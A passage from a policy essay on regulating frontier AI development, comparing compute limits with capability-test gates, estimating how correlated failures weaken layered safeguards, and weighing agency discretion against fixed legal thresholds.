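| A company puts its whole allowance into one very capable model | Allows it | Can stop it |
| A company trains a model on hidden chips and tells nobody | Misses it | Misses it |
| A model that needs little compute has a dangerous skill nobody tests for | Misses it | Misses it |
| A thief copies the weights of an approved model | Does not prevent it | Does not prevent it, unless the gate requires strong security |

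The compute limit can also make the gate more reliable. felipecalerof wants to keep capability growth slow enough for tests to catch a dangerous ability as it emerges. If models improve by 15 points a year on Epoch's index and are tested every three months, they gain just under four points between tests. If automated research tripled that rate, they would gain about 11.

Two layers protect much less if they depend on the same information. Suppose each has a 10% chance of failing to stop a dangerous model. If they fail independently, both fail 1% of the time. But if officials set the compute limit using the same capability tests as the gate, one bad test can make both fail. If such a shared failure happens 5% of the time, and each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, both fail about 5% of the time. A government could keep the layers more independent by setting a maximum for research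 compute that applies whatever the tests show, and using test results only to lower it.

A tax could add another layer below the compute cap. Weitzman notes that combining a price with limits on quantity does better on average than using either alone, because a regulator can always choose settings that reproduce the simpler rule. This assumes that the regulator chooses well, and it leaves out the cost of running a more complicated system.

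### Who should control the adjustments?

Any official who can adjust a limit can also misuse that power or give in to lobbying, as with the risk ceiling. Weitzman remarked in 1974 that an executive agency could adjust a pollution charge more flexibly than a legislature could change a quota, but might give in more easily to special interests. The IFP advises against creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. felipecalerof reports the concern that governments would use authority to slow AI even when it is the wrong tool, which is a reason to delay creating that authority.

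The case for discretion is that fixed numbers go out of date. If efficiency triples each year, then after three years a permanent cap of 10^26 FLOP on training runs will allow models that would originally have needed 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly three times the compute of the hypothetical company's flagship. Fixed numbers also do not end lobbying, because companies can try to influence the law before it passes and campaign for its repeal afterwards.

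A legislature could give an agency limited discretion. For example, the law might let the agency set the share of compute for capability research anywhere between 2% and 10%, provided that it uses a published formula, gives its reasons and applies the same share to every large developer. This would make it difficult to single out one company, but companies would probably lobby over the formula and the tests that feed into it. If a forecast was so wrong that the right share lay outside the range, the legislature itself would have to act, perhaps within weeks.
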